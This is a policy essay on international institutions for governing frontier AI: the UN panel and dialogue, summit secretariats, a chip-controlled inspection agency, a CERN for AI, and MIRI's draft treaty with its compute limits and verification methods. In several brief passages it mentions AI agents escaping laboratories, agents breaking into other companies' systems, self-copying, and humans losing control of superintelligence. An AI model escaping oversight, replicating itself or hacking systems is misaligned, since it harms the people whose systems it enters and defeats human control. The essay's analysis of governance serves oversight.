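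Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay independent of industry, because four of its members work mainly for big American technology companies. Their presence may be less harmful than it sounds, because the panel can only summarise existing research and companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models. The better remedy is to get more of that evidence published, which outside evaluators such as METR could do.

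Maas and Villalobos also cite an older objection to copying the IPCC, made by Roberts. Almost two decades of international climate assessments came before the IPCC, while scientists still disagree about some of AI's risks. This is a reason to expect less agreement from the AI panel, but hardly a reason to do without one, because a clear account of what researchers disagree about would be useful to two governments that rank the dangers differently.

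In November, a committee of the General Assembly voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution on AI in development that also covers support for the panel and its sister forum, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the result as a blow to Western control. Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway voted against. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. The vote therefore doesn't show that these countries have turned against the panel, though it does show how easily governments can end up fighting over a scientific body.

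### A seat for every government

The sister forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and gave every government an equal seat. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first in these submissions, while most other groups put safety first. This split explains a lot about UN debates on AI.

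The session's closing call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026) did not oblige anyone to act. Komaitis (2026) writes in *The Internet Had a North Star* that the Americans and Chinese were technically present but reluctant to make commitments with everyone else. He thinks the deeper problem is that governments have no common aim for AI. The internet's builders disagreed about many things, but they all wanted any network to be able to connect to any other.

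Some tasks don't require the shared vision that Komaitis asks for. The American and Soviet navies had no shared vision of the sea when they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement; they only wanted to avoid collisions. Governments that cannot agree on what AI is for can still agree to tell each other when an AI agent escapes. But his criticism is hard to answer when the goal is an ambitious worldwide regime. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

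That week the UN also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. It will work on access to AI and will not regulate anyone. An open letter complained that the commission had no members from civil society or universities.

The next Dialogue is set for New York in May 2027. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part. A government that can't afford to send a delegation gains little from an equal seat, and paying for those delegations would be one of the cheapest ways to make the forum more legitimate.

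### From Bletchley to Geneva

The AI summits began outside the UN, and their hosts can invite whom they like, including companies. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea's summit in Seoul followed in May 2024, then France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summits' names have shifted from safety to action and then to impact. Switzerland plans to hold the next one in Geneva in 2027.

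The Seoul summit produced the most concrete promises. Sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and many have done so, though often in vague language. Governments promised to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but that summit ended without agreed thresholds. The French hosts had other priorities, such as jobs and public-interest AI, and there was no permanent staff to remind participants of their Seoul promises.

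Belfield therefore suggested a permanent secretariat, which would work for each host in turn and follow up with companies and governments between summits. This small reform would have a good chance of success because it needs neither a treaty nor much money. Switzerland could set up the secretariat before the Geneva summit and start it with a single task, publishing a list of earlier promises and who has kept them.

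The summits' informality has also been useful. Governments could share information widely at a large meeting that included China, and make more detailed agreements at a smaller one for American allies. The UN would find this two-track format difficult to copy.

### An inspectorate that controls access to chips

None of these bodies can check what a company is doing. The best-known proposal for a body that could do this is an IAEA for AI, which companies, academics, Guterres and others suggested in 2023 without much detail. Belfield gave a more detailed proposal for an International AI Agency that would write common safety standards, monitor whether developers followed them and help other countries benefit from frontier AI.

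He expects it to grow gradually out of cooperation between safety institutes. If several institutes agree on how best to test for a dangerous ability and then require that test at home, they have written an international standard. The agency could begin with easy checks, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised, and leave audits of large data centres until last. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a variant in 2023 in which the international body would certify countries, and each country would check its own companies. A government would not have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, but everyone else would have to trust its officials.

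Belfield's agency has the usual weakness of inspectorates, which is that a state can refuse to join. He would deal with this through a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept the IAEA's safeguards. The incentive would work as follows:

1. A country makes its frontier developers report large training runs, protect their models from theft and accept outside tests.
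2. The agency checks that the country enforces these rules and certifies it.
3. The states that make advanced chips and chipmaking tools allow large exports only to certified countries.
4. A country that breaks the rules loses its certificate and can't buy the next generation of chips.
5. It can buy again once it complies.

The penalty works because chips become outdated too quickly to be worth stockpiling. If leading developers double their computing power every year, a country that starts level with them and then stops importing has half as much as they do after one year and an eighth after three. Exporters can impose the penalty by ending sales, without seizing or destroying anything. Belfield counts only five places whose participation matters: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

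This would give countries like the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips and have no law on frontier AI, a strong reason to pass one. It would also stop small states from becoming what Belfield calls compute havens, where developers could train models without oversight, much as companies use tax havens to avoid tax.

Access to chips is weakest as an incentive for the United States and China, the two countries whose membership matters most. The United States designs the chips, so the other exporters could hardly threaten to withhold them. China has been turning away Nvidia's H200, though it might be more interested in the newest chips. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely anyway, given the hostility between the two countries, China's objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Such an agency could raise standards among America's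 allies and customers, but it would do nothing about Chinese laboratories, and Washington would point to them whenever the agency asked too much of American ones.

Belfield can fairly reply that export controls currently give China no way to earn back access to the best chips, whereas his agreement would. But that offer would work only if China believed the US would keep selling as long as China complied. The US loosened its chip rules and tightened them again within a year, and neither change had anything to do with how safely Chinese companies develop AI. China would have reason to want a certificate only if Trump bound himself and his successors to honor it.

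### How far the nuclear analogy goes

The comparison with nuclear energy is better on the physical side than many critics allow, and worse on almost everything that happens after training.

| | Nuclear energy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled dual-use item | 1 to 3 companies at many steps |
| Visible sites | Reactors and enrichment plants | Very large data centres |
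| Can someone copy the product? | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Who runs the projects | Mostly states and utilities | Mostly private companies |
| Pace of change | A reactor runs for decades | A frontier model leads for months |

Belfield answers three objections to the nuclear analogy, including that software is intangible. He replies that training is not, because it takes expensive equipment and as much electricity as a large power station can produce. Inspectors could therefore monitor training runs as they monitor uranium enrichment. This is right about training, but a spy can carry a finished model out of the building, which no one can do with a reactor. The argument also depends on progress continuing to require enormous amounts of computing power in one place. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed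 or if training could be spread over many sites.

Another objection is that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree on the danger from AI. Belfield expected tests of new models to settle part of the disagreement. The tests have helped, and Washington and Beijing now share a concern about escaped agents, though they have not agreed on any limit.

The IAEA's record is mixed. Some critics call it a failure, though Belfield notes that 178 states belong to it and that most assessments are favourable. It missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War and gained broader powers afterwards. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later, but few other countries have followed its example. An AI agency might have less opportunity to learn from a failure like the one in Iraq.

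An AI agency would also have less time than the IAEA had. The IAEA opened in 1957 and agreed on its template for full inspections only in the early 1970s. Belfield finds this encouraging, since it means an institution can start small. But frontier developers now release new models several times a year, so an AI agency that grew at the IAEA's pace would be ready only after most of the decisions it was meant to influence had been made.

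The closest nuclear precedent is a plan that failed. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. A country that leads in AI today and offers to share control after its rival submits to inspection can expect the same refusal.

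### A CERN for AI

Proposals for a joint laboratory vary in ambition. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an international project for safety research, with large computing resources and access to leading models. The same year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more ambitious Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else.

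The ambitious version would end the race among the countries that joined, because they would all be part of the winning project. It would also be more legitimate than leaving decisions to a few companies, since dozens of governments would choose the aims and share the results. This worked well at CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954, less than ten years after fighting each other, and whose scientists have worked together ever since.

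But two of the rules that made CERN easy to trust don't suit frontier AI. Its convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A frontier model has military uses even if its makers don't want them, and publishing its weights would make those uses available to everyone. An AI laboratory that kept secrets would have to decide which members could see them. Staff from 30 countries could include spies for several of them. Keeping some countries' staff away from the model would reduce that risk, but those countries would be paying for a project they could not check.

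Putting the world's only superintelligence in a single laboratory would also concentrate power. Any government able to seize the laboratory would have a strong reason to do so, and the host government could do it most easily. Members could require several countries to approve each new use of the model. That would help prevent misuse by one official or company, but it is harder to see how it would stop a host government that sent in troops. The allied project modelled on the F-35 fighter would put the US government in charge, so it would gain security but give up the legitimacy that a CERN for AI is supposed to bring.

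Cost is another problem. CERN spends roughly $1.7 billion a year, well under 1% of what the largest cloud companies invest. To compete at the frontier, governments would have to outspend those companies or take over their data centres.

The modest version, a joint safety laboratory, avoids most of these problems. It can publish much of what it finds, and neither great power would lose its lead by helping it. Ho and colleagues worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies and struggle to get access to the best models. Access is now less of a problem, because strong Chinese open models let outsiders study systems not far behind the frontier without asking permission. Some safety methods also make a model more useful, so rivals could still hesitate to share them. Even so, governments could plausibly start a joint laboratory of this kind in 2027.

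### One body or many

AI governance today is a regime complex of UN bodies, summits, the OECD, two rival American and Chinese clubs, and the calls of the past autumn. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that this was its likely future, because no single institution could cover so many different problems. In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp looked at other fields to see whether one central body would do better. They thought a well-designed one could, but warned that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many bodies.

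Several separate bodies can be set up faster than one central body. Macron needed six states to launch the Paris call, while a treaty organisation would have taken years. But once a central body exists, it can act faster because nobody has to argue about who is responsible. Governments know which organisation to notify during an epidemic, whereas an AI company dealing with an incident faces the same confusing mix of offices and deadlines that followed the hospital break-in above.

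A central body under the UN would be more legitimate, since every state could join. Few people in countries such as Kenya or Peru had a say in choosing the signatories of the White House Accord. But wide membership usually weakens obligations, because terms that 193 governments accept have to be acceptable to the least willing of them.

Forum-shopping is the main drawback of having many bodies. The United States prefers Pax Silica, where it sets the terms, while China prefers the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization, where it has more support. Each can claim to be cooperating without meeting the other's demands. A single body would end forum-shopping only if the great powers had to use it, and nobody can force them to.

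States can also leave an institution. In January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, and in the same month Trump ordered it to leave dozens of other international bodies, including the IPCC. The trade system shows that other members can preserve some cooperation when a powerful state obstructs an institution. From 2017 the United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals court, and by December 2019 the court had too few left to hear cases. The European Union, China and others then set up a substitute among themselves. Such workarounds are easier in a regime complex, where other bodies already exist and can take over some of the work.

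An institution's ability to survive without the United States matters less in AI, however. A trade court can still settle a dispute between the EU and China, but an AI agency without access to American laboratories would miss most of the world's frontier developers. The United States has also grown more hostile to central bodies. In 2025 it and Russia voted against a UN resolution on military AI. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before, but now feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

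The choice of institution depends on its job. Research and incident reports benefit from having many sources, provided they use a common format. A limit on frontier models needs a single body with final authority, but that body only has to include the states that could break the limit. This is why a draft treaty gives the task to a council of the United States and China instead of to the UN.

### What became of the safety institutes' network

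Belfield hoped that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the foundation of his proposed agency. Ten countries and the European Union agreed on the idea in Seoul, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have since run joint tests of models and learned how much results can vary with the language and method of testing. China has an equivalent body but did not join the network.

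The network has survived Trump's return by becoming more technical. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025. That December the network did the same and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name is clumsy but sensible, because a government that dislikes regulation can still want accurate measurements. American officials have stayed involved in the network.

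The network sets no binding standards and cannot inspect anyone. Türkiye's proposal to open it to every willing country would make it more representative but also make confidential work harder. A better first step would be to keep the core small and publish its testing methods for others to use. Members could then invite Chinese experts to join a test of an open model, where neither side would have secrets to protect.

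### What the G20 could do

The G20 includes the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, so its members include nearly every country that builds frontier AI. The main exception is Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Maas and Villalobos mention a proposal to give the G20 a coordinating committee for AI governance. G20 leaders could create one quickly if they agreed, because they wouldn't need to amend a treaty or build a headquarters.

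They are unlikely to do so in Miami this December. The Trump administration has cut the American presidency's agenda to deregulation, energy and new technology, which leaves little room for a new regulator. Trump also said he would not invite South Africa, which signed the September call. The most useful achievable outcome is a sentence in which all members name an office for AI incidents. Trump could accept that without giving up anything, because he has already agreed to an incident channel with Xi.

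Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and its leader wants AI high on the agenda. Britain has a precedent in the April 2009 London summit, where G20 leaders turned a small group of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board. The board watches for dangers to the world's financial system, proposes standards and has members review one another's progress. It has a small staff in Basel and cannot force countries to do anything, yet most large economies have adopted much of what it recommends.

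An AI version could use the UN panel for evidence and the institutes' network for tests, and would report to leaders who can act on its findings. But it would lack two advantages that the new board had in 2009. The banking crisis had frightened every participating government, and the board's officials already had the power to give orders to banks. Few AI officials have that power over laboratories. Britain has no law on frontier developers, and could start by passing one before it asks other countries to.

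## Drafting a binding limit on AI development

Any institution meant to limit frontier AI needs a text to apply. Neither great power has published one, but researchers have written several. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a moratorium that draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. It contains fifteen articles, with notes on the treaties they draw on.

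The text is a sketch. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its drafters are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law, and it calls their numbers best guesses. The draft is still useful because it shows how much a government would have to accept to get a limit that held.

### The fifteen articles

| Article | Purpose | Main models |
|---|---|---|
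| I | Ban superintelligence and steps towards it | NPT |
| II | Define terms and thresholds | – |
| III | Create a governing council and a technical body | Board of the IAEA |
| IV | Limit the size of training runs | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), Washington Naval Treaty (1922) |
| V | Register AI chips and bring them together | START I (1991) |
| VI | Track new chips from the factory | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) |
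| VII | Check what chips are doing | IAEA surveillance, START I |
| VIII | Restrict research | US Atomic Energy Act (1946) |
| IX | Enforce the research limits | The same act, a 1994 scheme to employ Soviet weapons scientists |
| X | Share intelligence, protect whistleblowers, inspect suspected sites | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XI | Settle disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII | Permit sanctions and, as a last resort, force | UN Charter |
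| XIII | Test new models | IAEA reporting |
| XIV | Amend and review the agreement | NPT, Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XV | Govern withdrawal | Chemical Weapons Convention, Outer Space Treaty |

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so they presume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Article I also requires more than the NPT, which forbids nuclear-armed states to help others get nuclear weapons. A party to this agreement would have to help stop outsiders from building superintelligence, or at least not hinder efforts to stop them.

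The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Either could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, that body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would allow the quick revisions that AI requires. But if the two governments could not agree, the threshold would stay the same and become less effective every year.

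Within 120 days, each government would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The 1922 naval treaty also began with inventories, and it then required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

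The article on research covers work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many sites, or produce better AI chips. It does not cover research on particular uses, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis.

No article explains how a country joins or when the agreement takes effect, even though it is meant to cover the world. The incentive to join is clearer, because members could normally buy AI chips from each other, while sellers would normally have to refuse outsiders. Outsiders would even need permission to buy ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which dates from about 2011. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement that includes the United States.

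### How long sixteen chips would take

The main limits are on the number of operations used to train a model. Below 10²² operations, anyone may train freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only listed methods. Training above 10²⁴ is illegal, except for exempt uses such as self-driving cars. The limit for further training an existing model is 10²³.

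The cluster limit of 16 chips follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second together and need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format in which an H100 runs about twice as fast, which makes the times much shorter.

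| Number of H100s | 10²² operations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A secret training run from scratch would take two years, which is long enough to make it unattractive. The limit on further training of an existing model is much easier to break, because a cheater could start from a strong open model and reach the limit in about ten weeks with 16 unregistered chips.

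The 10²⁴ limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using it, but nobody could train a similar model from scratch by the same methods. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) lists other proposals with thresholds from 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

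### How better algorithms erode the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. According to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number of training operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued after the agreement took effect, matching a model that initially took 10²⁴ operations to train would soon take far fewer.

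| Years after the start | Operations for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

A few months later, training the same model would take fewer than 10²² operations, and developers don't have to report runs that small. Developers who obeyed the law would also be able to build more capable models. After about two years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 10²⁵. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

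The council could respond by lowering the limits. To keep restricting AI capabilities as tightly, it would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Within five years, inspectors would be looking for gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, which was roughly two years' progress at once. This is the best argument for restricting research, because a compute limit alone would slow AI without stopping it.

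The estimate may now be too low. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled everywhere, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic, the operations needed would fall ninefold each year, and a limit that would have lasted four years would last two.

AI's growing role in research also undermines one of the draft's assumptions. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because running the models of August 2025 did not seem to speed up AI research much. They acknowledged that once it did, an agreement would also have to control how models are used, with more intrusive checks. METR's finding suggests that models are close to this point or have already passed it, so negotiators who started from the 2025 draft would also have to write rules for using existing models.

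### When should the limit end?

The draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and a consensus that the methods work.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that earlier treaties mainly explain how a state can leave and do not define when a treaty has achieved its purpose. He instead suggests a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

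It would be much easier to persuade a legislature to accept a five-year limit than one lasting several decades, but ending the limit suddenly would be dangerous. Unless the research rules worked, each operation would by then achieve about 240 times as much as at the start, and every developer would be waiting for the day the limit ended. Raising the limit in small steps, which Finke also envisages, would reduce the shock.

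The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build and members might need to respond to an outsider building one. The draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before it left.

When a state leaves the agreement, what happens to its chips matters more than how much notice it gives. A state that kept 100,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. But it is hard to imagine either great power dismantling its data centres at the other's request, so a rule requiring departing members to dismantle theirs would in practice bind smaller members.

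### Milder designs

A negotiator who cannot get a full ban has other options.

| Design | What a negotiator gives up | What a negotiator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | The freedom to continue once a model shows an agreed danger | No cost until then |
| Cap on the pace of automated research | Sudden advances and some secrecy about internal work | Time for testing, and a lead that lasts longer |
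| Red lines on particular uses | A few weapons or forms of attack | A quick agreement on dangers both sides recognise |

**A conditional pause** takes effect when a model reaches a set level of ability. Finke's examples include copying itself without help, doing a large share of today's intellectual work and carrying out serious cyberattacks alone. An ability threshold targets the danger more directly than counting operations does, but nobody has written a definition that a determined developer couldn't evade. A company that wants to avoid the pause also has a reason not to test thoroughly for these abilities.

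The other difficulty is being ready in time. An agreement written in 2025 with autonomous hacking as its trigger might have required a pause in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. No government then had the means to carry out an international pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that states first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology for shutting down dangerous projects worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button". Such preparations would be worthwhile even if the two governments never agreed on a trigger.

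The leading country would normally reach the trigger first. It would refuse to pause alone while its rival caught up, so both countries would have to stop when either reached the trigger. China would then be agreeing to halt because of an American model it might not be allowed to examine.

**A cap on the pace** of automated research would limit how much AI could improve in a given period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) includes this option, and Amodei's waiting period for new models is a simple version of it. A cap would suit Washington better than a fixed ceiling, because a ceiling lets a follower keep improving until it catches up. If both countries halved their pace, a lead worth seven months of progress would take 14 months to close. Beijing might ask for better access to chips in return.

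A cap needs a measure of progress that both sides accept, and much of the progress happens inside companies. The same paper warns that a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except its favourite.

**Red lines on uses** are the easiest to agree on. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November would be one if the governments wrote it down. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology early. The protocol bans using and transferring the weapons but not testing them. A red line on uses of AI would also leave testing unrestricted. For example, a ban on letting AI launch missiles would have no effect on a model that escapes from a laboratory.

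### Arguments against a ban

The most basic objection is that nobody has proved the danger. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would never accept a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. That figure rests on expert opinion, and experts disagree. In a 2023 survey the draft cites, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI surpassed people at every task, so most put the chance lower. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers are also divided over whether runaway self-improvement is possible.

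A small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify large sacrifices, so uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a better objection in its analysis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind the draft. Even if the danger is real, supporters of a ban must also show that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments need it now, and the book argues both points far less fully than it argues the danger itself.

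Scher and colleagues partly answer the question of timing by pointing out that a limit becomes harder to apply each year as chips spread and algorithms improve. This is a strong reason to start registering chips soon, but a weaker reason to ban new frontier models at once.

A ban would also forgo benefits. The draft lets people keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, so a hospital could keep its current tools but would miss out on whatever the next general-purpose models could have done. Investors would lose much more. Anthropic's valuation, for example, depends heavily on models it has not built yet. The drafters admit that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but they do not estimate them.

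### Liberty and rule by two states

The draft's research rules would be the hardest part for a democracy to accept. Members would have to ban teaching or publishing prohibited research, and officials could interview AI researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

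Their American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act, is legally shaky. The Act makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated free speech.

Scher and colleagues argue that the present course threatens liberty more than the agreement would, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That outcome would be terrible but is uncertain, whereas the agreement's surveillance would begin on the first day. In China, it would also give the state another reason to watch scientists. Governments could begin by restricting what research they fund, an early step the draft suggests, which would interfere much less with free speech.

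Other countries' complaint is that the United States and China could amend the agreement for everyone without another member's vote. The rest could only make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. But the draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because it would hold American and Chinese developers to the same training limits as everyone else, whereas the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The council can also admit new members, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies are essential to chipmaking, would have good grounds to demand seats before signing.

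### Could it be ratified?

In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Trump would first have to submit the treaty, and with 56 Democrats in the new Senate, supporters would need at least 11 Republicans if everyone voted. Making the limit binding on companies would take a separate law, which the House would also have to pass. Congress passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, a year after the Senate approved the treaty.

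In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification. It follows the Communist Party's leadership, so Xi's view would probably decide the outcome. But a Chinese signature does not guarantee ratification. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The US Senate rejected it three years later, and China has never ratified it.

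A president can bypass the Senate by making an executive agreement or a political commitment, but a successor can easily abandon either. Barack Obama reached the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. A country that had given up frontier training would want a stronger guarantee.

At least one member of Congress supports a ban, though ratifying a treaty would take 67 votes in the Senate. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of superintelligence. VOA reported that the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said action could not wait until 2027.

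### The draft and the events of 2026

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their text under current conditions. They assume leaders will first come to see superintelligence as a threat to their own countries, whoever builds it. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition between former rivals who face an urgent common danger.

In November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Under the draft, the United States would give up that lead. The draft would also let members buy AI chips from each other with few obstacles, whereas Washington tightened its controls on sales to China three days before the two leaders met.

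The two governments' conduct fits the draft's preparatory stages a little better. Scher and colleagues imagine a joint declaration in which each side promises not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Each would also start tracking its own chips. Later they would open secure channels, warn each other of large training runs and test ways to verify compliance with a limit before signing one.

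By early December, Washington and Beijing had agreed on a channel but had not made the declaration or promised to exchange information about their chips. The Straits Times reported that, according to China's account of the summit, they will draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and cooperate more on AI. A promise not to use AI to attack hospitals or power grids would fit such a plan, though it would be hard to prove who had broken it. Washington has a reason to want that promise, since Bessent has complained about Chinese cyberattacks.

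## Checking and enforcing compliance

Neither Washington nor Beijing will give up frontier training unless it can check that the other has done the same. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026) that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of dangers.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide compliance checking into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored data centres, finding existing hidden chips, and ensuring that monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. Most of the eight proposals they compared focus on monitored chips. The available methods vary widely in what they can detect.

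| Method | What it finds | What it misses | How intrusive | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips sold before tracking began | Inspectors in chip plants | Feasible now, but nobody does it worldwide |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones | Low for satellites, higher for power records | Ready |
| On-site inspection | The number of chips at a declared site | What the chips compute | High | Ready |
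| Devices on or beside chips | What chips compute | Chips without the devices | High, unless the devices protect secrets | Pilots |
| Records of training runs | False claims about a declared run | Runs that nobody declared | High | Early research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Small, loyal teams | Moderate, but risky for staff | Ready |
| National intelligence | Possibly any violation | Unknown | High, and without consent | Ready |

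### Following chips from the factory

Because so few plants make advanced chips, inspectors could record every chip as it left the factory and again when a data centre installed it. Rival powers have monitored each other's factories before. From 1988, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to be enough today, since governments could halt production in the worst case. But they leave politics out of their analysis. China makes its own AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to SMIC's plants as well as TSMC's.

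Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If 1% of those were in one place and were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, within 28 hours they could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

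The Megaspeed case suggests that the United States has trouble tracking even its own exports. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the November export rule requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, and that a Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. An international register would need the same records, so Washington could build part of it for its own purposes.

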